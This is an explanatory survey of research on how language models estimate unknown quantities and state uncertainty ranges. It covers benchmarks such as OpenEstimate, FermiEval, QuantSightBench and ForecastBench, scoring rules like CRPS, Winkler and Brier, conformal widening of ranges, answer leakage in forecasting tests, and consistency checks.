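If the answer to a question was published long ago, a model may recall it instead of estimating it. Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) mostly avoided this problem in *OPENESTIMATE* by computing new statistics from existing data. They took salaries from the job site Glassdoor, company finances from the database PitchBook and health measurements from NHANES, a US government survey. They then filtered the records by up to three randomly chosen conditions and averaged what remained. One statistic might be the average weight of US adults who have diabetes, take medication for depression and have cholesterol above a certain level. Few of these averages are likely to appear in any text, but someone who knows the field can reason towards them. The benchmark has 178 statistics, including a few unfiltered ones that a model could have seen.

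The model answers with a probability distribution for the true average, known as a prior. Renda and colleagues score its centre by how far it is from the truth, and the whole distribution by the continuous ranked probability score:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

F(x) is the probability that the model gives to values up to x, and y is the true value. The term 1[x ≥ y] is 0 below y and 1 from y on, which is the curve F would follow if the model put all its probability on y. The score adds up the squared gap between the two curves, so lower is better.

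The score penalises both overconfidence and excessive caution. Suppose the true average weight is 80 kg and the model's estimate is a normal distribution centred on 84 kg. With a standard deviation of zero, the estimate scores 4.0, the size of its error in kilograms. It scores 2.9 with a standard deviation of 2 kg, 2.4 with 4 kg, and 5.0 with 20 kg, which is much too vague.

Renda and colleagues compared the models' estimates with estimates from five records drawn at random from the group being estimated, such as five patients who meet all the conditions. The table shows how often the prior of OpenAI's o4-mini, one of the better models in the test, was closer to the truth than estimates from 5 or 30 records. The last column is o4-mini's CRPS divided by that of the five-record estimate, so values above 1 mean the model did worse.

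| Domain | Closer than 5 records | Closer than 30 records | CRPS ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries | 37.0% | 8.7% | 2.42 |
| Company finances | 50.8% | 50.8% | 1.01 |
| Health | 74.3% | 37.8% | 1.17 |

Renda and colleagues conclude that the models' priors are about as informative as five sampled records. For o4-mini, the number is lower for salaries and between 10 and 20 for health. Even on health questions, its continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) was worse than that of an estimate from five records, so when o4-mini was the less accurate of the two, the gap tended to be larger than when it was the more accurate.

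Five samples can provide very little information. If 3% of a city's residents need treatment, a random sample of five residents will include no one who needs it about 86% of the time.

The comparison also depends on how the five-record estimate works. It starts from a supposedly flat prior, which for most quantities is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 10⁵, or a standard deviation of about 316. Renda and colleagues use the same numbers whatever the units. If n records have mean x̄ and variance s², the standard formula for combining them with this prior gives

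estimate = x̄ × 10⁵ / (10⁵ + s²/n)

The prior is weak only if the fraction is close to 1. The table shows how much of the sample mean remains with five records, assuming plausible spreads.

| Quantity | Assumed standard deviation | Share of sample mean kept |
|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol, in mg/dL | 40 | 99.7% |
| Salary, in thousands of dollars | 40 | 99.7% |
| Company funding, in millions of dollars | 300 | 85% |
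| Salary, in dollars | 40,000 | 0.03% |

The prior is harmless for health measurements like cholesterol, but it would pull every estimate of a salary in dollars almost to zero. If the salaries had been in dollars, o4-mini would therefore have won nearly every comparison. It lost most of them, so the salaries were almost certainly in thousands of dollars.

Company funding is the doubtful case. PitchBook's figures are in millions of dollars and vary enormously, so the prior may pull the five-record estimate well below the sample mean and make the model look better than it is. That might help explain why o4-mini did equally well against 5 and 30 records. It may also be because a few huge companies account for much of the average, and even samples of 30 records often miss them. The published figures don't separate the two explanations.

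Renda and colleagues also tested whether a model's prior helps when there is little data. They combined five records with either o4-mini's prior or the flat prior and compared the results. The estimate that used o4-mini's prior was closer to the truth in about 70% of cases in every domain. This is good evidence that the model adds information in health, where the flat prior is weak, but the advantage there had disappeared by 30 records.

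All six models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have replaced them. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, misread units so badly that Renda and colleagues left it out of their main comparison. Current models may be worth more than five samples, but we can't tell from these results how much more.

### Estimates from relevant data

Models do much better when the prompt contains data close to the answer. Besides repeating the expert studies, Lorenz and Fritz tested their panels on quantities with known values. They used three cybersecurity benchmarks with published success rates for various AI agents. For each test, they hid one success rate, showed the panel the other rates along with descriptions of the agents, and averaged five panelists' estimates.

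The estimates from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 correlated strongly with the true rates (0.91 to 0.98). Their average errors were 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12.3 to 20.0 points for guessing the average of the other agents.

The panels were using what they knew about the agents. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names and descriptions, the correlation fell to −0.22 on one benchmark and −0.40 on another. A panel that guesses near the average would be expected to produce a negative correlation, because hiding a high score lowers the average of the rest. On the third benchmark, BountyBench, part of the high correlation came from large differences in difficulty between its three types of task. Within a single type, the correlation was 0.71.

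The models weren't simply remembering the results either. Two of the benchmarks came out after both models' training data ended. On the third, Lorenz and Fritz asked the models for the success rates without showing them any data, and the errors were about three to four times as large.

Estimating a hidden agent's score from other agents' scores is easier than a Fermi problem because it needs one comparison instead of five factors, and the neighbouring scores limit how wrong the estimate can be. One panelist estimated 30% for GPT-4o, placing it below two agents that scored 60% and 38% and above one that scored 22.5%. A reader can check all three scores and judge whether the ranking is reasonable. On one benchmark, the largest deviation came where the hidden agent had outperformed every agent the panel saw, so the panel had no higher score to compare it with.

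The contrast with OpenEstimate doesn't isolate the effect of data, because the models and the quantities also differ. A success rate can't be off by a factor of 100 when the model can see the other rates. But Rahgouy and colleagues found a similar benefit from supplying facts when they kept the model and the questions the same.

Although the estimates were accurate, the panelists' ranges of plausible values were unreliable. They contained the true rate in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz say that readers shouldn't treat the ranges as calibrated confidence intervals.

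## Stated ranges that are too narrow

A reader should be able to judge from the range around an estimate how wrong the estimate might be. Suppose the clinic study examined 2,000 visitors, and the model estimates that 36,000 residents need treatment, with a 95% range of 27,000 to 45,000. The arithmetic is right, but the range accounts only for chance in which visitors the study examined, not for the difference between visitors and other residents. If 9,000 residents need treatment, even the bottom of the range is three times the true number.

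### How to score a range

If a model is well calibrated, its 90% ranges contain the true value 90% of the time. The share that actually do, its coverage, is

coverage = (1/n) Σ 1[Lᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ Uᵢ]

L and U are the ends of a range and y is the true value. Each term in the sum is 1 if the range contains y and 0 otherwise.

A model can achieve high coverage by giving ranges too wide to be useful. If every answer in a test lies between 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and 10¹⁰⁰, a model that always gives that range has perfect coverage. It could even hit 90% exactly by giving that range for nine out of ten questions and a range that cannot contain the answer for the tenth.

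The Winkler interval score penalises both width and misses. For a range with confidence 1 − α,

score = (U − L) + (2/α) × d

where d is the distance from the true value to the nearer end of the range, or zero if the range contains it. Lower is better. At 90% confidence, α is 0.1 and each unit of distance costs 20 points. Suppose the true value is 10⁷, which is 7 on a powers-of-ten scale. The range 3 to 5 is 2 wide and misses by 2, so it scores 2 + 20 × 2 = 42. The range 2 to 8 scores 6, and the range −100 to 100 scores 200.

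With the factor 2/α, a model gets its best expected score by reporting the range that matches its own probabilities. Raising the lower end slightly reduces the width by that amount, but adds 2/α times as much to the penalty whenever the true value lies below the range. These two effects balance on average when the true value has an α/2 chance of lying below the range, which is 5% for a 90% range. The same holds at the upper end.

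On this scale, the clinic range of 27,000 to 45,000 is only 0.22 wide, but at 95% confidence it scores 19.3 if the true figure is 9,000. A wider range of 4,000 to 40,000 would score 1.0.

### Ranges that miss too often

In October 2025, *LLMs are Overconfident* introduced FermiEval, a benchmark that measures how often models' ranges miss the correct answer. Its questions come from the Science Olympiad, a student competition, and include estimates such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania (about 10¹³). The researchers used 500 questions to adjust their methods and another 500 for testing. They tested small models of the time, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a Grok model from xAI. Each model could reason briefly and then had to give each end of its range as a whole power of ten.

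The 99% ranges contained the true answer only about 65% of the time. Asking for a higher confidence level barely helped. GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained the true answer 63% of the time when the prompt asked for 90% ranges, 59% for 95% and 64% for 99%. With 500 questions, each figure has a margin of error of about four points, so there may be no real difference between them.

At 99% confidence, a range is penalized 200 points for every power of ten by which it misses. GPT-4o-mini's average score was 237.6 and it missed 36% of the answers, so its average miss was about three powers of ten, or a factor of 1,000. A few enormous misses could account for much of that average.

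Larger and newer models also give ranges that are too narrow. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 400 questions about population statistics, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious. The models' 95% ranges contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings. Claude Opus 4.5's ranges contained it 42.6% of the time, compared with 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. With more reasoning effort, the models gave wider ranges relative to their estimates, but those ranges didn't contain the true value significantly more often.

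Some of these ranges were also in the wrong place. For percentages from a US health survey, the models' median estimate was 18.0%, while the true median was 40.3%.

The question wording may explain part of the poor coverage. Hobor and colleagues wanted each model's uncertainty about the true figure, but in their example prompt they asked for "a 95% confidence interval". In a survey report, that phrase usually means the margin for sampling error, which is about four points either way for a 20% result from 500 people. A model that gave this margin would have answered a different question, as the clinic reply did. Hobor and colleagues didn't compare wordings, so we don't know how large this effect is.

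Coverage is also low in other tests, though rarely this low. The ranges from Lorenz and Fritz's panels missed too often, and in *QuantSightBench* (2026), a forecasting test, the best model's 90% ranges contained 79.1% of the outcomes.

### Seeing only a slice of the possibilities

*LLMs are Overconfident* proposes that coverage stays near 65%, whether the prompt asks for 90% or 99%, because models have a kind of tunnel vision. Suppose the evidence available to a model implies a probability distribution F over the possible answers. On each attempt, the model uses only a slice of F and treats it as the whole distribution. The slice contains a fixed share β of the probability and starts at a random quantile level I between 0 and 1 − β.

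For a range with confidence 1 − α, the model cuts α/2 of the slice from each end. Measured in F's cumulative probability, the range then runs from I + αβ/2 to I + β − αβ/2. Wherever the slice starts, the range contains

(1 − α)β

of the total probability. (The paper's appendix prints this as (1 − α)/β, which must be a slip because it can exceed 1.) If true values behave like random draws from F, this is also the coverage. As the requested confidence approaches 100%, coverage approaches β and can't rise any further. With β at 0.65, the formula predicts coverage of 58.5%, 61.8% and 64.4% for ranges at 90%, 95% and 99%.

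GPT-4o-mini's results roughly fit this prediction, but they also fit a much simpler explanation. Coverage would also be flat if a model always gave its best guess plus or minus one power of ten, whatever confidence the prompt requested.

Asking the same question many times would help distinguish the two accounts. If the model draws on a different slice each time, its ranges should vary, with the lower ends scattered over 35% of the probability in F. Someone could then reconstruct the full 99% range by taking the 0.5th percentile of the lower ends and the 99.5th percentile of the upper ends. The paper proves that this would work if the theory is true, but doesn't report a test. If the model just writes narrow ranges around the same guess, its ranges will hardly vary and pooling them won't help.

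The theory also assumes that F is accurate. If a model is mistaken about the subject, F may be centered on the wrong values, and using all of it won't bring coverage up to 99%. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that repeated answers from small models shared nearly all of their error, which suggests that such mistakes are common.

Some evidence suggests that narrowness is the main problem when models have data to work with. *CausalDS* (2026) asked twelve models to estimate causal effects from data and give 95% ranges. Of the ranges that missed the true value, 72.5% had a centre within 25% of it but typically needed to be about 2.7 times as wide to include it. This is consistent with the slice theory, but also with a habit of writing narrow ranges.

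Another version of the theory is that written reasoning makes a model overconfident because, once the model has followed one line of argument, its answer is more certain than it would be across all the arguments it might have written. This can't be the whole explanation, because Hobor and colleagues found similar overconfidence in two models that ran without an extended reasoning stage.

### Other ways to measure a model's uncertainty

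Researchers can fix the width of a range and ask how likely it is to contain the true value, instead of asking for the range itself. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) did this with questions about how long people live. A model received a person's sex and an age the person had already reached, guessed the age at death, and gave the probability that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculated the actual probability from US life tables.

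Five reasoning models had an average confidence of 53.5%, close to the actual probability of 54.2%. Six other models were overconfident, averaging 66.5% when the actual probability was 52.8%. Averages like these can hide errors that cancel. Across all eleven models, confidence was too high for the one-year margin (34.2%, when the true probability was 9.6%) and too low for the 20-year margin (80.5%, when it was 92.0%). The reasoning models' confidence still followed the true probability closely, with an average correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the others.

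This is encouraging, but the case is unusually favourable. Life tables show how widely ages at death vary, and the models may have seen them in training. Nobody publishes a similar table showing how far a clinic's rate is likely to differ from its city's.

The format of the answer also affects how often a model overstates its certainty. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model in situations where it should have been uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words, but in 80% when it had to give a numerical score. This result concerns confidence in an answer, so it may not apply to ranges.

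#### Token probabilities

Researchers can also estimate some of a model's uncertainty from its next-token probabilities, without asking the model to state it. FermiEval did this by having GPT-4o-mini answer with a single whole number and recording the probability of each option. The researchers added numbers to a set, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability passed the requested confidence. The range ran from the lowest number in the set to the highest.

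| Requested confidence | Coverage, stated range | Coverage, token range | Winkler score, stated range | Winkler score, token range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.9 | 33.3 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.6 | 52.7 |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.6 | 191.0 |

Ranges derived from token probabilities had much better coverage at every level but a worse score at 90%, presumably because they were too wide. Of the three commercial models, only GPT-4o-mini had enough token probabilities available for this method.

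Token probabilities are also much less useful if the model reasons before answering. Once it has written "therefore the answer should be C", it is almost certain to answer C, even if the argument was doubtful. Michael and colleagues give this warning about their own comparison, in which stated confidence was often slightly better calibrated than token probabilities.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) reports the opposite result for six open models. The researchers asked the models about each option of a multiple-choice question in turn. For all six chat models, the probability of the token "true" was better calibrated than a stated percentage. One likely reason for the disagreement is that a model had to give low confidence to the three wrong options out of four to do well in this test.

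Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that models are more confident in an answer when the prompt presents it as the model's own instead of the user's. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher, depending on how the researchers measured it. Someone who wants a second opinion on a model's estimate may therefore do better to present the estimate as their own. However, the researchers tested only multiple-choice questions, and a less confident model won't necessarily identify what is wrong with an estimate.

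#### Repeated sampling

Another method is to ask the question many times and use the spread of the answers as the range. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) finds that in question answering, repeated sampling usually works better than a single stated confidence, except in some cases where models are already accurate.

For estimates, this works only if the errors vary between answers. If every reply to the clinic question leaves out the same premise, the answers will be close together and the range will be narrow but wrong.

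A prompt can also ask for bounds and a reason for each. One of the prompts that Fortuna and Bertalanič used tells the model to state a value that the answer is certainly above, give the reason, and tighten whichever bound has the weaker argument. The final estimate is the geometric mean of the two bounds. However, the required format puts the final estimate before the bounds, so with extended reasoning switched off, the model had to give a number before writing any bounds. The reasons may therefore only justify the number already given, rather than expose a missing premise.

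#### Probes of internal activations

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small program trained to predict something from these activations. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) gave Llama-2-7B, an older open model, number sequences to continue. They sampled 100 continuations of each sequence and trained a probe to predict the spread of those samples from the activations alone.

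On artificial sequences, the probe's 90% ranges contained about 91% of the samples, and its 95% ranges contained about 96%. On real data from sources it was not trained on, its 90% ranges contained 82.1% of the samples, compared with 67.7% for a probe trained only on artificial sequences.

The probe uses less compute than repeated sampling, but it has the same limitation. Piskorz and colleagues measured coverage against the model's own samples, not the true next numbers. If a model gives nearly the same wrong answer every time, an accurate probe will produce a narrow range around that answer.

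A model's activations may still contain useful information that its stated confidence leaves out. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) found that a probe could detect when a model's calculation was running on corrupted input. The model's stated confidence depended more on whether the final output looked plausible than on the steps that produced it. Such a model might confidently report 36,000 patients simply because the number is believable. However, the clinic reply has no corrupted input to detect, and the paper warns that detecting such a state is not the same as predicting what the model will do.

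### Widening the ranges afterwards

If a model's ranges are too narrow by a fairly consistent amount, someone can measure the shortfall on old questions and widen new ranges to match. Conformal prediction is a way of doing this with a guarantee of coverage. The version in *LLMs are Overconfident* has four steps:

1. Collect n questions that resemble the new one and have known answers, and get the model's range for each.
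2. For each question, calculate s = max(L − y, y − U), which is how far the true value lies outside the range. It is negative if the value lies inside.
3. Sort these scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Call it q.
4. Subtract q from the lower end of the model's new range and add q to the upper end.

With 19 old questions and 90% confidence, the position is 0.9 × 20 = 18, so q is the second-largest score. If q is 3, the range from 3 to 5 becomes 0 to 8. It now contains the true value of 7 and scores 8 instead of 42.

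The guarantee holds even if the model is poorly calibrated. If the new question comes from the same source as the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. The score therefore has at least an 18 in 20 chance of being no larger than q, and when it is, the widened range contains the true value. The method needs at least 19 old questions for 95% confidence and at least 99 for 99%.

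On FermiEval, the adjusted ranges had almost exactly the requested coverage. At 99% confidence, the average Winkler score across the three commercial models fell by 59%, from 292.7 to 118.8. The paper's abstract gives 54%, which matches the improvement for GPT-4o-mini alone, from 237.6 to 109.0.

A score of 109 is still poor. If 1% of the ranges miss, and each power of ten by which a range misses adds 200 points to its score, the average score equals the average width plus twice the average size of a miss. For that sum to reach 109, the average width or the average miss must exceed 36 powers of ten. The ranges have the right coverage, but either they are too wide to be useful or the few that miss are very far off.

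Hobor and colleagues used a version that widens each range in proportion to its original width. They divided each estimate's error by the width of its range, used those ratios to choose a multiplier, q, and set the new range to extend q times the original width on either side of the estimate. Coverage rose close to 95% in most cases. They report that q was usually between 2 and 5, which makes the adjusted ranges 4 to 10 times as wide as the originals, not 2 to 5 times as they conclude. With a q of 3, an estimate of 40% with a range of 38% to 42% gets a new range of 28% to 52%. They also suggest that 15 calibration questions are enough, although a 95% guarantee needs at least 19.

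The guarantee applies to the average over many questions, not to each kind of question. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026) gives an example in which 90% of tasks have 99% coverage and the other 10% have only 59%. The average is the guaranteed 95%, but ranges for questions in the second group miss the true answer about four times in ten. An official can't tell which group the clinic question belongs to without known answers to similar questions.

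The old and new questions must also be alike, and so must the model's settings. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small models with a coverage target of 90%. With the same models and kind of questions, coverage was 90.2% when the settings matched but averaged 63.9% when they differed, for instance in how randomly the model chose its words or how precisely the computer stored the model's internal numbers.

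Coverage can fall further when the data come from a different group of people. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), which studied programs that predict kidney disease rather than language models, coverage fell from 97% to 22% when the patients came from a different dataset. The paper recommends tracking coverage as a warning that a program is being used outside its valid domain. This requires learning the true answers later, as a hospital can when its patients are diagnosed, so an official whose city never carries out a full count would get no warning.

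Even when the guarantee holds, widening a range doesn't improve the reasoning behind it. Suppose past questions show that a model's ranges need to extend another half a power of ten at each end. The clinic range of 27,000 to 45,000 then becomes about 8,500 to 142,000, which just includes the true figure of 9,000. A reply that gave the same original range based on a random sample of 2,000 residents would be widened by the same amount, even though its range was sound.

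## Projections, and what a later outcome can test

Using old questions to widen a range works only if new questions resemble the old ones. A projection similarly assumes that the quantity will keep changing as it has in the past. Suppose a clinic treats 100 patients a year. If the annual number grows by 5% a year, it will reach 100 × 1.05¹⁰, or about 163, after ten years. If it grows by 8%, it will reach about 216.

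A model could take either rate from accurate records, because growth might have averaged 5% over the past decade and 8% over the past three years. The arithmetic would be right with either rate, but the answer may give no reason for preferring one period to the other, or for expecting the growth to continue at all. The choice of rate matters more the further ahead the projection goes. The two rates give 105 and 108 patients after one year, and 265 and 466 after twenty years.

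### Trends, base rates and scenarios

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 24 models project the future of simulated worlds. In one simulation, based on the strategy game Civilization, a model read a report on a game at turn 60 and forecast what would happen by turns 90 to 210. The researchers had replayed each game 1,000 times from turn 60, so they knew how likely each outcome was.

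Most quantities in the game grow strongly after turn 60, and the models forecast too little growth. A quarter of outcomes should exceed a forecaster's 75th percentile, but 55.8% exceeded the models' 75th percentile at 150 turns ahead. A model that extended the slow early trend would make this mistake, though Lee and colleagues scored only the forecasts, not the reasoning. They found the same failure in forecasts of historical US measles cases.

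The models also did worse than the base rate, which is how often something happened in similar cases. On questions where the true probability was between 5% and 95%, the average squared gap between forecast and truth was 0.103 for the best model and 0.074 for a forecast that averaged what happened in the other games. The comparison is a little unfair because the models hadn't seen the other games, so it shows that the base rate was valuable but not that the models ignored it. In a simulation based on SimCity, 17 of the 24 models beat the base rate on comparable questions.

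All 24 models overestimated the probability of rare events in the city simulation. The average true probability was 1.5%, while the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. Some overestimation was unavoidable because the researchers chose questions with low true probabilities, and errors near zero are usually upward. The researchers also used low reasoning settings where they could control them, so the models might do better with more reasoning effort.

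A scenario leaves out how likely its assumption is. "If growth stays at 8%, the clinic will treat 216 patients" is correct whatever happens to growth. Without the "if", it becomes a forecast, and the reader needs to know how likely 8% growth is. If the chance is 40%, with 5% growth otherwise, the average projection is about 184 patients. Detailed scenarios need more care because each added step makes them less likely. A scenario with five steps, each with an 80% chance of following from the ones before, has a 33% chance of coming true.

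Models often misjudge how much a condition should change a forecast. In the Civilization simulation, Lee and colleagues told the models one true fact about a game's future and asked the same question again. Where the fact mattered, models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time, but often by the wrong amount. On average, the revised forecasts were no better than the originals. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) also lists conditional forecasts as an open challenge for AI forecasters.

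### What an outcome tests

An outcome can show that a projection was accurate without showing that the argument for it was right. If the clinic treats 160 patients in the tenth year, the projection of 163 was accurate, even if the number of patients stayed at 100 for nine years and then jumped when a neighbouring clinic closed.

A single outcome is weak evidence even about the projected number. A well-calibrated forecaster's 90% ranges miss one time in ten, so one miss doesn't refute a range. Ten questions are also weak evidence, since the same forecaster's ranges would contain the outcome on eight or fewer of them about 26% of the time. On 1,000 independent questions, the ranges would contain between about 881 and 919 of the outcomes 95% of the time, so a total of 791 would be very strong evidence of overconfidence.

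Real questions aren't fully independent, because one event, such as a pandemic, can affect many of them. If hits and misses had an average correlation of 0.01, then by the formula Kohli used for judges, 1,000 questions would carry as much information as 91 independent ones. The expected share of hits would then be between about 84% and 96%, and 79.1% would still fall outside that range.

Researchers usually score forecasts on yes-or-no questions with the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a 50% forecast always scores 0.25.

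Calibration alone can favour a less useful forecaster. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster who gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to everyone else looks worse calibrated, because one in five of the 10% forecasts comes true. The Brier score correctly ranks the second forecaster as better, at 0.0085 against 0.0099.

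The Brier score also has a weakness, because skill at forecasting rare events changes it very little. Always forecasting 5% for events that happen 5% of the time scores 0.0475, and even perfect foresight would lower that only to 0. A model can gain about twice as much by lowering its score from 0.25 to 0.15 on questions that are close to a coin toss.

### QuantSightBench

*QuantSightBench*, published in April 2026, tests numerical projections on the scale needed. Its 1,000 questions come from news articles and have answers dated between September 2025 and January 2026. Eleven models searched a fixed collection of about 320,000 news articles from January to August 2025, then gave 90% prediction intervals for the answers.

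None of the models reached 90% coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest at 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 was lowest at 61.5%. Three of the models also gave ranges at 80% and 95% confidence. These three widened their ranges when the prompt asked for more confidence, but not by enough. GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, hardly widened its ranges on FermiEval.

Coverage fell as the quantities grew. For true values between 1 and 10, most models' ranges contained the answer more than 80% of the time. For values above 100,000, most models' coverage was below 65%, and several fell below 50%. Large numbers may themselves be harder to estimate, or they may come from harder subjects, such as national budgets. The published breakdown doesn't separate these explanations.

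More reasoning effort helped some models. The researchers tested this without search, giving the models only a short background text:

| Model | Coverage, low effort | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 71.4% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% | not available | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 78.4% | 76.0% |

Each figure has a margin of error of nearly three points, so the small changes for GPT-5.1 may be noise. Its coverage with search was 74.6%, no better than without it.

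Coverage also fell as the number of search rounds rose, from about 86% after one round to 65% after five. The researchers warn against concluding that searching makes forecasts worse, because models probably search more when a question is hard. Measuring the effect of searching itself would require varying the number of searches on the same questions.

The paper's three sample questions raise doubt about what the benchmark measures. One is how much climate finance developed nations have agreed to provide each year by 2035, and the answer is 300 billion dollars. Governments agreed on that figure at the UN climate conference in November 2024, so the question is about a past decision, although the money is for the future. Another is how many deaths officials had confirmed by October 2025 in the June 2025 crash of Air India Flight 171. That count may well have been final before the test period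 began. The third is the size of the 2025 silver deficit, which is closer to a true projection. But the answer comes from an article published by January 2026, so it is probably an analyst's estimate rather than a final figure.

The researchers filtered out questions that a model could answer by recalling a fact, but the climate question seems to have got through. Three examples are too few to estimate how many others did. If a tenth of the questions were already settled and Gemini 3.1 Pro got all of those right, its coverage on the rest would be 76.8%. Settled questions would therefore probably make the models look better at projection than they are, which strengthens the finding of overconfidence.

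### When the answer leaks into the test

Leakage is a general problem in tests that use past events. To avoid waiting for outcomes, researchers often ask a model to forecast from an earlier date, using questions whose answers they already know. Paleka and Goel's team describe several ways those answers can reach the model.

The first is simple deduction. A test in 2025 might include a question written in 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. A model can work out that the answer is no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and the researchers couldn't yet have recorded a yes. Such shortcuts affected at least 3.8% of the questions in a benchmark by Halawi and colleagues and at least 10% in one by Tao and colleagues.

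Questions written from news stories after the event have a related problem, because news reports mostly cover things that happened. One asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. On the benchmark that contained it, even simple classifiers could answer more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions correctly.

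Search engines leak answers too. Paleka and colleagues searched for pages about Nihon Hidankyo from before October 2024 and found one, supposedly from January, that mentioned the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which was announced that October. A search engine can also rank old pages by what later became important. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 showed the city's virology institute prominently. A fixed collection of articles, like the one in QuantSightBench, reduces this risk.

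Finally, a model may know about events after its official training cutoff. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that restricting information by date doesn't remove what is already in a model's parameters. Paleka and colleagues argue that models could have used these shortcuts, so a high score alone isn't good evidence of forecasting skill. They don't show that any of these flaws changed a published result.

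### How models compare with human forecasters

ForecastBench avoids most of this leakage because its questions are about events that haven't happened when the models submit their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, generates "dataset questions" from series such as share prices and conflict records, and takes "market questions" from platforms where people forecast or bet on events. The institute compares the models with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records.

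In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave the best model a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters. By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from Cassi AI, combines several models with searches for recent information. It also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which often require judgement about one-off events.

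"Indistinguishable" here means that the data don't rule out equal accuracy. The p-values were 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the xAI and Google DeepMind systems. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024 and on different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

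*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a similar outcome from a direct contest on the forecasting site Metaculus. In summer 2026, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that is far from significant (p = 0.935). Four of the professionals still did better individually than every bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by about 20 points.

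In October 2025, models were 0.020 behind and improving by about 0.016 a year. At that rate, they would catch up in about 15 months. The institute itself projected parity in late 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028. Parity seems to have come a few months early, well inside the range. That is a good result for the projection, but it doesn't show that progress was linear, because many other patterns would also have put parity within a range of more than two years.

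These results are weaker evidence about long projections. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that the questions resolved so far are mostly short-term. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the comparison, but the point is sound, because a wrong growth rate causes little error over a short period.

Parity is also weak evidence that the systems' reasoning is sound. Paleka and colleagues note that a system with search can find the current market probability and copy it. Its forecast may then be accurate even though its written argument contributed nothing. They suggest measuring how much a system improves on the crowd's forecast, which it couldn't do by copying.

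### Checking answers before the outcome

Nobody can wait until 2035 to decide whether to trust a projection for 2035. Consistency checks offer a partial test in the meantime, because they compare a model's answers to logically related questions. Suppose a tenant asks a model four questions about next winter, each in a separate conversation:

- Will the winter be colder than average? The model says 30%.
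- If it is colder, will the heating bill exceed £1,000? The model says 80%.
- If it isn't colder, will the bill exceed £1,000? The model says 20%.
- Will the bill exceed £1,000? The model says 55%.

The first three answers imply a probability of 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38, so at least one of the four answers must be wrong. The check doesn't show which one. The fourth answer, 55%, would be right if the chance of a cold winter were 58% and the other two answers were correct.

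Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, developed ten such checks. They measure an inconsistency by how much a bettor could make from it without risk. If a model gives 60% to each of two candidates and only one can win, a bettor could sell it a ticket on each for 60 cents, with each ticket paying $1 if that candidate wins. The bettor would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1. The actual measure uses a logarithmic betting market, which makes errors near 0% and 100% count for more. For a question and its opposite, probabilities of 50% and 60% score 0.01, while 89% and 1% score about 0.06, although both pairs add up to ten points away from 100%.

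On questions from forecasting sites, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model of the time, failed 58% of the checks on a question and its opposite and 56% of those on two wordings of the same question, with the limit set at 0.01. Across models, more consistent models tended to be more accurate, though better models may simply be better at both. The link was strongest for a check on conditional probabilities, whose violations had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on those questions. Some other checks showed hardly any link.

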